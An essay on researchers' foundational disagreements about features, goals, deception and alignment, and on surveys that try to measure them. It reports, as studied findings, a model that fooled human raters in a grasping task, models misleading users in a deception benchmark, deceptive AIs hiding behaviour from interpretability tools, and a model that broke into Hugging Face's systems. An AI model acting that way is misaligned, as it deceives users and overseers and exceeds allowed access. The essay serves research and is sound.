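# Surveying alignment and interpretability researchers on their foundational disagreements

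## What can a survey show about a field's basic disagreements?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. This is hard because nobody writes a modern AI model's behaviour line by line. Engineers write a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers in a neural network until its outputs earn high scores, but a network can earn high scores without behaving as intended. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) cites a system that people tried to teach, by rating its attempts, to grab a ball with a claw. It learned to put the claw between the ball and the camera, which looked to the raters like a successful grasp.

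Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained model. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. "Mechanistic" interpretability tries to recover the learned computations. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active units out of many thousands. They hope that each unit will stand for something a person can recognise. If they do, researchers might be able to find in a model's internal activity something that its answers conceal, which is why many alignment researchers care about this work.

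Alignment and interpretability have both borrowed everyday words for their central ideas. Researchers ask what a feature is, whether a model has goals, and whether it deceived anyone. These questions are foundational because they concern a field's basic concepts or assumptions, and how researchers interpret many results depends on the answers.

### Three results that turn on a word

A feature is, roughly, a unit of what a network has learned to represent. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random numbers from which training starts, and then matched each unit in one SAE with its closest counterpart in another. In Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, only 30% of the units had a close match. If features are things the model really uses, each SAE must have missed a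 great many of them or produced units that are not features at all. If a feature is instead a useful way to divide up the model's activity, the mismatch is less troubling, since two useful divisions need not coincide. Paulo and Belrose favour this second view, but it counts against some researchers' hope of listing every feature in a model and so checking that it would never lie. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, later trained 96 SAEs on the older model GPT-2 and found that although some units almost never reappear, together they span a region of activity that does. That helps researchers who will settle for regions, but does little for those who wanted the full list.

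The word "goal" raises a similar problem. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model steer through a small maze to a target square. One version of the maze contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Whether it had the goal of getting the key depends on what "goal" means. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues note in *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) that people speak of a thermostat as "trying" to keep a room at a certain temperature. In that loose sense, the model may well have had the goal. But if having a goal requires an internal representation of it, counting moves cannot show whether the model had one.

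How researchers define deception can change how honest a model appears. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on software tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 misled its own user in 2.5% of cases, by presenting requirements it knew to be impossible as achievable. When users openly asked for help misleading someone else, it helped in 44.2% of cases. Liu and colleagues count both as deception, but a reader who keeps the word for misleading the person one is talking to would call the same model fairly honest. Role-play also makes deception hard to identify. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a test in which a model plays a guard who assures the President that a breached facility is secure. The test's rules would mark the answer dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool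 anyone, since Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with descriptions of its own posture and gaze, as if writing fiction. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI "scheming", calls for less "unwarranted mentalistic language" in a field whose claims can influence policy.

Published papers are a poor guide to how many researchers hold each view, because a few people write many of the papers and most people never state their definitions. Descriptions of the field therefore rely on impressions. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a position paper about a large machine-learning conference, describes "immense disagreement" among experts and presents this as a perception. A survey can replace such impressions with counts, but a badly designed one will mix up several quite different states of opinion that look alike from outside.

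### Five states of opinion

Suppose that 100 interpretability researchers read a short account of the maze with the useless key and then rate the statement "The model had the goal of collecting the key". The question and all the numbers in the next five paragraphs are invented for illustration. The account is a vignette, which describes a case so that respondents can judge whether a concept applies to it. The statement is a Likert item, which respondents rate on an ordered scale, here from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

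In the simplest outcome, 88 of the 100 researchers disagree, most of them strongly. They think the key merely distracted the model. This would show broad agreement among the researchers, and reporting the key as a goal in a paper would require justification.

Now suppose that 45 disagree strongly, 45 agree strongly and 10 choose the middle. Asked in a follow-up what would happen if the experimenters moved the key further from the path, those who saw a goal expect the model to make detours, while those who saw none expect it to walk past. These two groups are camps, because their members understand one another but hold different beliefs about the model, and an experiment could produce evidence against one side.

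If researchers are mostly uncertain instead, 80 people might choose the middle answer, with the rest spread evenly around it. The mean is still 3, as it was for the two camps, so readers need the full results to tell whether researchers are divided or uncertain. The middle answer is also ambiguous, because it may mean "I don't know", "partly" or "the question makes no sense". A careful questionnaire offers these as separate answers.

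In a verbal dispute, the answers again split 45 to 45, but the two sides interpret the statement differently. Those who agree mean only that assuming the model has a goal helps predict its moves. Those who disagree mean that nobody has found an internal state that represents the key and steers the model. If the survey replaces the statement with two, one for each meaning, nearly all 100 respondents give the same pair of answers. The original item could not have revealed this agreement, because its totals are the same as in the case of the two camps.

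The last case begins like the first, with 88 researchers disagreeing. The survey then also asks respondents to predict their colleagues' answers, and on average they guess that only 50 will disagree. So most of the field shares an opinion that most of it believes is controversial. Researchers in that position may write papers arguing against a view that few people hold, or keep their opinion to themselves.

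Similar totals can hide differences in meaning. In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) had AI models judge the same 120 conversations for deception. Two of the judges passed 82% and 80% of the conversations, but they disagreed about 26 of them and both flagged only 10. One judge tended to object to mild concessions under pressure from the user, and the other to literal factual slips. Human respondents could diverge in the same way, which is a good reason to use several vignettes and compare the answers case by case.

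Real disputes, including those about "alignment", are rarely purely verbal or purely substantive. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find that the word covers three ideals: systems that carry out tasks reliably, systems that do not worsen harmful social trends, and systems that will not take control from humans. Much of the resulting confusion is verbal, but some is substantive. A researcher who wants reliability would count training a model to make fewer false statements as progress, while one who fears a takeover may object that it makes the system more competent without making its aims any safer. They would still disagree about whether to do the work if they stopped using the word "alignment".

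Researchers disagree about whether their differing uses of "feature" reflect an ambiguous word or a substantive dispute. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) attribute some of the trouble to ambiguity, since the word sometimes refers to a component inside the model and sometimes to a property of the input, such as a curve in a picture. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) also lists several uses but attributes them to "genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis". Each diagnosis may be correct for some researchers, and a survey could count how many fall under each.

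### Four kinds of question

What a survey can show also depends on the kind of question it contains. Some questions are about definitions, such as whether a contradiction is enough to count as deception. *Lying to Win* (2026) counts a model as deceptive if, in a guessing game, it denies every remaining candidate across parallel copies of one conversation. But under the scoring rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), "a contradiction alone is insufficient evidence of deception". More data about the models would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about what the word "deception" covers.

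Questions of present fact are about what is already the case, whether or not anyone knows the answer. One example, which Ngo and colleagues call an important open question, is how far existing models of a common type plan towards goals that they represent internally. A forecast is about what will happen, such as whether interpretability tools will reliably catch a deceptive model by 2030. A question of priority is about what people should do or value. Barez and colleagues distinguish "pragmatic" interpretability, which works towards particular safety tasks, from "ambitious" interpretability, which aims at complete understanding. Two researchers could agree on every fact about SAEs and still choose to fund different kinds.

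The separation matters because different kinds of disagreement have different remedies. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) suggest translation for definitions, data collection for facts, critical tests for beliefs about causes, and bargaining or reframing for values. They used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Optimists and pessimists about human extinction differed mainly in their forecasts and beliefs about causes. Definitions and values mattered much more in the debate over AI companions, where guests disagreed about what counts as human connection. Speakers left about 40% of their definitional premises unstated, compared with 9% of their factual ones. Podcast guests are not a sample of alignment researchers, so the exact percentages may not apply to the field. But researchers probably also tend to leave definitions unstated,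 which explains how they can argue for years without noticing that their dispute is about words.

It also explains why a popular survey question, the date at which AI will reach human level, reveals little about how researchers understand concepts such as "feature" and "deception". Two researchers can name the same year while holding opposite views of what a goal is, or share every definition and still differ by twenty years because they disagree about the supply of chips. The spread of answers also reflects both what respondents expect and what they take "human level" to mean. Jha and colleagues quote OpenAI's charter, which refers to systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", and a Google DeepMind scale on which a "competent" system equals the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks. One person could sensibly give a different date for each.

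### Whose opinions the numbers describe

A survey's target population, the people it is meant to describe, seldom matches its sampling frame, the list researchers use to contact them. For example, a frame of authors at major conferences would miss interpretability researchers who publish elsewhere. Barez and colleagues draw on enough work without peer review that they mark it in a separate colour.

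The response rate is the share of people contacted who answer. Suppose 400 researchers receive a questionnaire and 100 return it, a rate of 25%, and 80 of those 100 accept some definition. The true share among all 400 could be as low as 20%, if everyone who didn't answer rejects the definition, or as high as 95%, if they all accept it. These extremes are unlikely, but error arises whenever the people who answer differ from those who don't. This error is called nonresponse bias.

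A survey's results can depend heavily on who answers it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports estimates by visitors to an event at Harvard University of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. Before the event, their median answer fell in the band from 40% to 60%. When Grace and colleagues put nearly the same question to AI researchers in 2023, the median was 5%. The visitors had chosen to attend, which may account for much of the gap, but the wording, answer format and year also differed. Each figure describes the people who gave it, and it would be a mistake to report either as what "people who know about AI" think.

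### What a majority cannot settle

Suppose a well-run survey found that 70% of interpretability researchers use "feature" to mean a unit of an SAE, as *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) does, and not a direction in the model's internal activity, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines it. That would be good evidence about usage, and useful to anyone reading the field's papers, but it would not make the definition right. A scientific definition is good if it helps people explain, predict and change what they study, and a majority can settle on one that does this badly. There may also be no single best definition. Williams and colleagues point out that one way of dividing up a network may be useful for controlling its outputs and another for detecting deception.

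A survey also cannot settle facts. Sen Sharma and colleagues count something as a goal only if the model commits to it before acting, can reach it by different means, and keeps it active while acting. In a coding model, they found 122 attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text, whose combined output carried the next step of a task. When they copied that output into a program in another language, the model carried out at least part of the same step there in up to 96% of trials. This is evidence about the inside of a model, which a survey of opinions cannot supply. A survey could show how many researchers define a goal by those three requirements, and so how many will interpret the experiment as Sen Sharma and colleagues do.

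## What have surveys of alignment researchers asked, and what did they find?

The main surveys of alignment researchers have asked how likely a catastrophe is, which research looks promising, and what respondents think their colleagues believe. None has asked what researchers mean by a feature, or what they require before they will say that a model has a goal. The answers are useful, and so are respondents' repeated complaints that they would have answered quite differently if they had interpreted some word another way.

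### Two questions about catastrophe

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI issues. He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts passed the questions on to colleagues at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the funder Open Philanthropy. Forty-four people (about 38%) replied.

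Both questions asked for the probability that the future will be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been. The median answer was 20% when the cause was too little technical research on AI safety, and 30% when the cause was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted. These answers predate ChatGPT, so they may not reflect what the same people think now.

Answers varied widely around the medians. On the question about AI systems not doing what people wanted, one respondent answered 2% and another 96%. The mean answer was 80% among the five people who named MIRI as their employer and about 21% among those who named OpenAI. Bensinger ran the survey partly because he suspected that organisations differed a good deal. But only 27 of the 44 respondents named an employer, so each organisation's figure comes from only a few people, and nobody named DeepMind.

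Some of the spread came from the wording. One person who answered 50% had included futures in which nobody ever builds AI advanced enough to bring about the best outcomes, and said that on a narrower reading the answer would be more like 15%. Another noted that the people deploying an AI may want bad things, so a disobedient system could be an improvement. Taking the question literally lowered that respondent's answer from 56% to 38%. Readers also disagreed about what "drastically" meant. Bensinger would have counted losing a tenth of the future's value as drastic, while others thought the word implied that very little value remained. He later said he would probably have preferred to put a number in the question.

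Bensinger's results are harder to interpret because a survey from the year before found a median of only 10%. It asked 75 respondents from an overlapping set of organisations for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, meaning extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Its question also counted deliberate misuse, so the answers should if anything have been higher than Bensinger's. MIRI staff made up a much smaller share of its respondents, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Bensinger's median was still 26% when he left out MIRI staff and everyone who had named no employer. He pointed to the earlier survey's answer format, a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low numbers look normal.

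In 2017, Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a claim much like his survey question about too little research. Of the 19 respondents who fitted that description, 11 (58%) did. About six days before publishing the results, he posted his questions and invited readers to forecast the averages. One forecaster expected a median of 10% on the question about too little research, half the actual figure. Another correctly expected MIRI staff to stand out but guessed too low overall. Since anyone who read the post could take part, these forecasts are weak evidence of how well alignment researchers know one another's opinions.

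### Guessing what colleagues think

AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, tested that directly. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report the answers of about 125 alignment researchers in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. They recruited nearly all of them by posting on LessWrong, an online forum popular in the field, and offered to give $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. Respondents took personality tests and rated statements about alignment on a five-point scale. They rated each statement twice, first on whether they believed it themselves and then on whether they thought the alignment community as a whole believed it.

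Respondents were most excited about interpretability and about evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. They were less excited about practical methods such as editing or retraining existing models, less still about plans to have AI solve alignment, and least about theoretical work. They correctly guessed that the community would rank these directions in the same order. That may not be very hard, since anyone in the field can see which topics attract papers and jobs.

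Respondents were much worse at predicting the community's views on two other subjects. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of what people can, within five years, but they thought that the community did. They also expected their colleagues to see safety work as incompatible with work on capabilities, which makes AI systems more powerful. Respondents themselves mostly rejected the statement "Advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals", and they also rejected a ban on alignment research that might advance capabilities.

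Respondents underestimated how many colleagues agreed with them, much like the invented researchers in the previous section who all thought their common view was controversial. Berg and colleagues compare these errors to the false consensus effect, although that effect is the opposite tendency, to overestimate how many people share one's opinion. If the finding is right, an alignment researcher might drop a useful project because it could also improve capabilities, wrongly expecting colleagues to object.

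There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. First, respondents were guessing the views of the whole community, but Berg and colleagues could check those guesses only against the views of the people who answered the survey. If researchers at the largest AI companies expected AGI sooner than everyone else and were less likely to answer, the respondents might have been right about the community and wrong only about the sample. Second, someone who is certain that 55% of colleagues lean towards a statement could reasonably tick "strongly agree" on the five-point scale when asked whether the community believes it, and the results would then look as if that person had predicted strong agreement. Asking for a percentage would avoid this. Berg and colleagues suggest that a future tool could let people predict the full spread of answers.

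Their explanation of the capabilities result also goes further than the data. They suggest that researchers see capabilities advancing so fast that alignment work could hardly speed them up, which would fit with over 60% of respondents supporting pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. But "mutually exclusive" is a very strong phrase. A researcher who worries constantly about contributing to capabilities could still reject it because some projects advance both alignment and capabilities.

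In the comments on LessWrong, one reader questioned whether the sample represented the field. This reader had given up on the survey, finding it long, full of compulsory questions and sometimes badly phrased, and suspected that the people who finished were mostly junior and less involved in alignment. The reader also suspected that many of the 18% of respondents who said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation ran small or informal groups, and added that a survey from a little-known company would put off many of the people whose opinions mattered most. AE Studio's side replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year, and listed employers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

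The reply is good evidence that most respondents were alignment researchers, but weaker evidence that they were typical. An organisation could be on the list because of one employee, and nobody knows how many eligible people saw the post, so the response rate is unknown. Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved for two years or more. These figures may reflect the field in 2024, or just the kind of people who answer surveys on LessWrong.

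One item did address a foundational question by asking respondents to rate whether alignment is fundamentally about controlling AI or about coexisting with it. Women were slightly less likely than men to choose control. Berg and colleagues report this as a difference between the sexes, but it is also a hint that respondents did not all mean the same thing by "alignment" when they rated statements about it.

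### Statements that people read in different ways

In June 2026, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), which tries to build compassion for all sentient beings into AI systems, began polling people on disputed points about alignment. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) opened with seven statements, and anyone could vote on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people interested in doing good as effectively as possible. Respondents immediately disagreed about what "alignment" means. One took it to mean serving the goals of an AI's users and creators, and so saw no reason why it should end factory farming. Another wrote that people interested in decision theory usually mean something very sophisticated by it, while others just mean an AI that behaves like a well-intentioned person.

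The pollsters' replies to such comments show that people with different views can cast the same vote. One statement was about whether "partially aligned" AIs would keep their values after reflecting on them. A respondent objected that the phrase was meaningless because an AI is either aligned or it isn't, and the pollsters replied that "100% disagree" was the right vote for that view. Another statement was that robust alignment requires work during pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Brazilek and colleagues wanted people to disagree if they thought later training was enough, but also if they thought only an entirely new approach would work, so an optimist about current methods would have voted the same way as someone who had given up on them.

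The larger round came at the end of July. CaML first had a panel of 14 researchers privately rate 14 statements on an 11-point scale from −5 (strong disagreement) to +5 (strong agreement). It then put those statements and one more to the forum, where they received 1,444 votes, an average of just under 100 per statement.

The statement closest to interpretability research was "Deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviours from mechanistic interpretability tools". On the forum, 84% agreed. The panel's mean was only +0.4, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean) of 2.6. CaML describes the panel as "more uncertain", but the mean and standard deviation can't distinguish uncertainty from disagreement. An even spread over all 11 points would have given a standard deviation of about 3.2, so the panellists' answers weren't clustered near the middle.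 Their comments suggest both uncertainty and disagreement. One thought that deceptive AIs would manage this only under strong training pressure or with great influence over training, while another said it would depend heavily on specifics.

The 84% is also less informative than it looks. A commenter on *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) pointed out that respondents were asked only whether deceptive AIs will be *able* to hide things, which will almost certainly happen at least once. On that reading, a researcher who expected interpretability tools to catch 99 deceptive systems out of 100 would still agree. The pollsters replied that full disagreement was meant to express confidence that interpretability would all but solve deception detection. Few people on either side of the debate are likely to be that confident.

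Another respondent complained that "deceptive AIs" was imprecise. The day after voting opened, the pollsters defined the term as AIs that are trying to hide features of themselves from humans and operators, so the earliest voters answered without a definition. The definition doesn't settle the dispute from the previous section about whether a model deceives anyone by contradicting itself, because the answer depends on what counts as "trying".

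The statement "Non-human suffering is neglected by the AI safety community" divided the forum most, with a standard deviation of 3.1. CaML thinks this was partly because people were making different comparisons. Those who agreed tended to mean that the subject gets little attention given how much suffering is at stake, while those who disagreed tended to mean that it gets more attention from the AI safety community than from the general public. Both can be true, so a pair of statements that spelled out the two comparisons might have produced broad agreement. Some disagreement would probably have remained, because one voter also thought that training AI to care about animals could end badly for humans, an objection that doesn't depend on how "neglected" is defined.

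The most interesting statement for questions about goals was "Most current evidence of misalignment is actually models role-playing a misaligned AI". CaML explained that role-playing covers behaviour that comes from a persona suggested by the test or from misunderstanding the task, rather than from "stable goals that would persist across ...". This combines two different causes, since a model that misunderstands its task isn't playing a role. CaML charted the average response but did not discuss it in its write-up, and the comments are more informative than the average. One voter called the question meaningless because a language model has no serious mode to contrast with role-play. Another saw no difference between role-playing misalignment and being misaligned. Others accepted the distinction but denied that role-playing explained the worst cases, such as a model that had broken into the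 systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The pollsters replied that this incident could also be role-play if the model thought the test expected it to hack. People who voted against the statement might therefore have disagreed with its claim about the evidence or rejected the concept altogether.

CaML's panel was unusual, though its write-up originally described the 14 members simply as researchers. A reader objected that about five of them worked mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience and at least two more focused on suffering, a much larger share than among core alignment researchers. CaML accepted the criticism and now describes most of the panel as focused on "s-risks", the risk that AI leads to suffering on an astronomical scale. The results reflect this focus, as the panel leaned towards the view that an extra unit of work on s-risks matters more than one on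 existential risks (+1.2), while the forum leaned against it (−1.2). Even if the 14 had been a random sample, their mean on the question about deceptive AIs would have been uncertain by more than a point in either direction.

CaML also acknowledges that respondents interpreted terms such as "suffering", "consciousness" and "neglected" differently, and that a vote in the middle could mean either neutrality or uncertainty. The instructions made the scale even more ambiguous, because voters were to treat their degree of agreement as the probability that the statement was true. One critic said that his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions, and that he would put very little weight on the results. He recommended making each statement clear enough to post on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Brazilek and colleagues replied that more detailed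 questions might be less accessible. Another voter reported changing an answer considerably after reading what the pollsters had meant. CaML helpfully published the complaints next to the polls, where anyone can use them to write better questions.

### A divide over evidence

In August 2026, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues published a more conventional academic survey, *Studying People to Study AI*. They surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and AI ethics and interviewed 17. They recruited mainly from people who had attended a conference on safe and ethical AI, and also through social media and searches for researchers who had written influential papers. Among the survey respondents, 32 did technical work, 26 studied AI's effects on people using methods from psychology or social science, 25 worked on governance, and 10 worked on philosophy and ethics.

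They wanted to know whether researchers value studies of human beings, such as interviews and experiments, as evidence about the dangers of AI, which is a narrower subject than the field's basic concepts. Respondents rated how serious and how imminent four risks were: programmers losing their skills, minority languages dying out, biased decisions in courts and hospitals, and human extinction. They then rated how useful several ways of studying each risk would be.

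The groups rated the risks similarly, even the risk of extinction, though governance researchers thought the risks were more imminent. The similarity is surprising because people often describe AI safety and AI ethics as hostile camps. The groups differed more over method. For serious harms that are already happening, social scientists rated studies of people 0.74 points more useful than the alternatives on a five-point scale. Technical researchers' preference for these studies was 0.32 points smaller. Technical researchers also collaborated least with other disciplines. In the interviews, some of them worried that using computational tests means assuming an answer to the most important question. One said that "the really hard part is actually defining what is a bad output".

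This suggests that researchers can agree about a danger while disagreeing about what would count as evidence of it. The measure is rough, however, because respondents rated particular proposals. A low score for interviewing teams that have deployed powerful AI systems, for example, might reflect doubt about that plan rather than about research on people in general. Bo and colleagues also suspect that they missed many of the researchers most sceptical of such work, in which case the real divide is wider. Only seven respondents worked in industry. The survey grouped interpretability with alignment, model training and mathematical proofs as "technical", so its results can't show whether interpretability researchers differ from everyone else.

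One proposal was to use mechanistic interpretability to make sure that an AI's decision-making is "fully understood and aligned". Respondents rated how useful this would be for reducing the risk of extinction. A high rating could mean that they expect the proposal to work, or only that they think it would be very useful if it did.

### The questions nobody asked

Several of these surveys came close to a foundational question. Berg and colleagues asked whether alignment is about control, and CaML's statements on role-play and deceptive AIs relied on ideas about goals and deception that respondents openly disputed. But nobody asked about the disputed ideas themselves. The missing questions include:

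- Is a feature something that a model really uses, or only a convenient description?
- Must a model represent a goal internally in order to have it?
- Can a model deceive someone without intending to, and what would count as evidence that it intended to?
- How much of a model's behaviour must a mechanistic account predict before it counts as an explanation?
- Which of its several meanings do researchers have in mind when they say "alignment"?

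No survey used a vignette to ask whether a model had deceived somebody. Only Berg and colleagues asked respondents to predict their peers' answers, and they asked about opinions on the field, not definitions. Respondents who explained what they took a word to mean generally did so in a comment box after answering the question.

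## What have surveys of AI researchers shown about disputed concepts?

Surveys of AI researchers outside alignment have come closer to foundational questions, asking whether language models can understand language, whether current systems are intelligent, whether AI will ever have experiences, and what "interpretability" means. Anyone who writes such a question can leave the disputed word undefined, define it for respondents, or ask respondents what they mean by it, and each option has drawbacks.

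### Leaving the word undefined

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers can handle human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, and targeted everyone who had written at least two papers for the field's main venues in the previous three years. Of those 6,323 people, 327 (about 5%) answered.

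Michael and colleagues asked respondents whether they agreed that some model trained only on text, with enough data and computing power, could understand language "in some non-trivial sense". They didn't define "understand", because some respondents would have objected to any definition, and instead asked people to use the word as they thought the community should. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed, rising to 67% when the model could also learn from images and other data.

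Many respondents said they would have preferred a definition, but only 3–5% chose "question is ill-posed", which the survey offered alongside "insufficiently informed on the issue". So nearly everyone had some meaning in mind, though not necessarily the same one.

Respondents who thought a text-only model could understand language were more likely to think that recent progress was leading towards AGI (a correlation of 0.42, where 1 would be a perfect match). They were less likely to think that NLP would need explicit representations of grammar and meaning to solve some of its important problems (−0.38). A purely verbal disagreement would probably not correlate with expectations about what the technology can do. But these correlations are modest, and someone who expects a lot from language models may also use "understand" more loosely. Agreement was 61% in the United States and 31% in Europe,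 which could reflect different expectations or different habits of speech. The statement was also very weak, claiming only that some text-only model could understand language in some sense, so a researcher who thought that no model in 2022 understood anything could still agree with it.

Other vague phrases caused similar problems. Half of those who took a side agreed that most recent research on building explainable models was "on the wrong track", but one respondent asked whether this meant asking the wrong question or finding the wrong solutions. The difference matters to interpretability researchers because only asking the wrong question would be a reason to abandon the subject.

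### How well researchers know their field

Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to predict what share of the target population would agree with each statement, choosing one of five bands (0–20%, 20–40% and so on). This avoids the problem with AE Studio's survey, in which people had to express such predictions on an agreement scale. The field was split almost evenly on whether text-only models could understand language, and respondents' average prediction of 49% agreement was almost exactly right.

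Respondents' predictions were much less accurate on whether scaling up existing techniques would solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP. On average, they predicted that 47% would agree, but only 17% did. They also expected 53% to want more use of insights from neighbouring sciences, and 82% did. Michael and colleagues conclude that NLP researchers hold false beliefs about their own field.

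Some of these gaps could arise without any false belief, because random guesses pull the average prediction towards 50%. Suppose half the respondents know that few colleagues agree with a statement and choose the lowest band, while the rest guess at random. The average prediction would be about 30%, even if only 17% agreed. Guessing could fully explain an average prediction of 47% only if almost everyone guessed. The result on explainable models is harder to explain this way, since 50% agreed and the average prediction was 36%. Random guessing would have moved that prediction closer to 50%.

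More confident respondents did not make more accurate predictions. Those who were "completely confident" missed by 20.9 points on average, slightly more than any other group. As in AE Studio's survey, however, predictions could be checked only against the views of the people who responded. Americans made up 58% of respondents, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main association, so some predictions may have been more accurate than they appeared.

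### Supplying the meaning

Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 researchers from fields including NLP, machine learning and neuroscience between November 2024 and January 2025. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* reports the results. Respondents received a list of possible criteria for intelligence and ticked those that mattered for their own use of the word. Ten of the criteria came with short definitions. Generalisation, for example, meant "successfully handling new types of data and situations".

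Respondents largely agreed on the criteria for intelligence. About 86% chose generalisation, and 83% each chose adaptability and reasoning. With two small exceptions, Højer and colleagues found no significant differences in these choices between research areas, occupations or career stages. But only 29% said that current systems based on large language models were intelligent, and here the groups did differ. About 56% of students said yes, compared with about 23% of senior researchers. The two groups seem to have had similar criteria but disagreed about whether the systems met them, which looks more like a substantive disagreement than a verbal one. The 29% figure reflects opinions of late-2024 models and may be quite different now.

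Respondents may agree on the criteria less than they appear to, because the meaning of each criterion is itself disputed. The survey described reasoning as logical inference, "deductive, abductive etc.", but respondents who accept that description could still disagree about whether a given model reasons. Selecting a criterion also doesn't show how much of that quality a respondent thinks a system needs.

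An unticked box is even harder to interpret. Højer and colleagues asked which criteria current systems such as ChatGPT lacked, and 47% of respondents did not tick embodiment, defined as being situated in a physical environment. Few of them can have thought that ChatGPT had a body, so they more likely skipped criteria they didn't care about. That undermines a comparison Højer and colleagues make with the 2022 survey. Only 36% ticked language understanding, which they take as a sign that opinion had shifted since the even split of 2022. But some of the other 64% may have skipped it because they didn't care about it, and the 2022 question was about what some possible model could do, not about current systems.

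Respondents also disliked the answer choices. Several said that intelligence was a matter of degree, and one asked for more "unsure" and "it depends" options. Another considered the concept of intelligence harmful because of its origins in eugenics and racism, but ticked some criteria "under duress" because the form required at least one. The results therefore include that person among those who use the word. Many others left after the background questions, just before the questions about intelligence. Højer and colleagues suggest that even interested researchers find it hard to specify what they mean by the word, though people abandon questionnaires for many reasons.

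A survey can also give every respondent the same definition. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 US adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). Respondents read that an AI with subjective experience would experience the world from one point of view, for example by seeing, hearing, or feeling pleasure or pain. The median researcher gave a 1% chance that such a system already existed, 25% that one would exist by 2034, and 70% by 2100. The public's medians were 5%, 30% and 60%.

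The shared definition did not produce agreement within either group. Among researchers, the mean probability for 2024 was about 12%, far above the median of 1%, so a minority must have given much higher numbers. Some of the remaining disagreement may be about what "experience" means, because the definition explains the word partly by using it. That is little help to someone unsure whether processing images counts as having visual experiences.

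The two groups also disagreed about which abilities require subjective experience, a difference that the dates alone do not show. Most of the public thought that an AI would need it to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. A majority of researchers did not think it necessary for any of the listed abilities. A member of the public might therefore take an AI therapist that performed at human level as evidence of experience, while a researcher might see only a capable program.

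### Asking researchers what they mean

In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) contacted 94 specialists and interviewed 14 of them, plus one person found through a referral. Ten of the 15 worked in industry and five at universities. The interviewers asked each to define "explainability" and "interpretability" and say how the two differed.

Seven of the 15 people said that "explainability" and "interpretability" were interchangeable. But ten said that explainability meant explaining a model's outputs, regardless of what happens inside it, and ten said that interpretability meant understanding the model itself, including its inner workings. At least two people must therefore have called the words interchangeable while also giving interpretability the narrower, technical meaning, which a question about synonyms alone would not have revealed.

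Similar definitions can also hide differences. One interviewee described interpretability as understanding "how model's weights are updated", which concerns training, whereas mechanistic interpretability mostly studies what a model computes after training. Dhaini and colleagues found that researchers' definitions varied more than those of people in industry. The sample included only five academics, so the finding is only suggestive, but it is plausible because researchers have more reason to draw fine distinctions.

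In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) reserve "interpretable" for models designed from the start to make decisions that are easy to follow. They class SAEs and mechanistic interpretability as explainability because both try to explain a model after training. Most of Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees would probably have called both interpretability.

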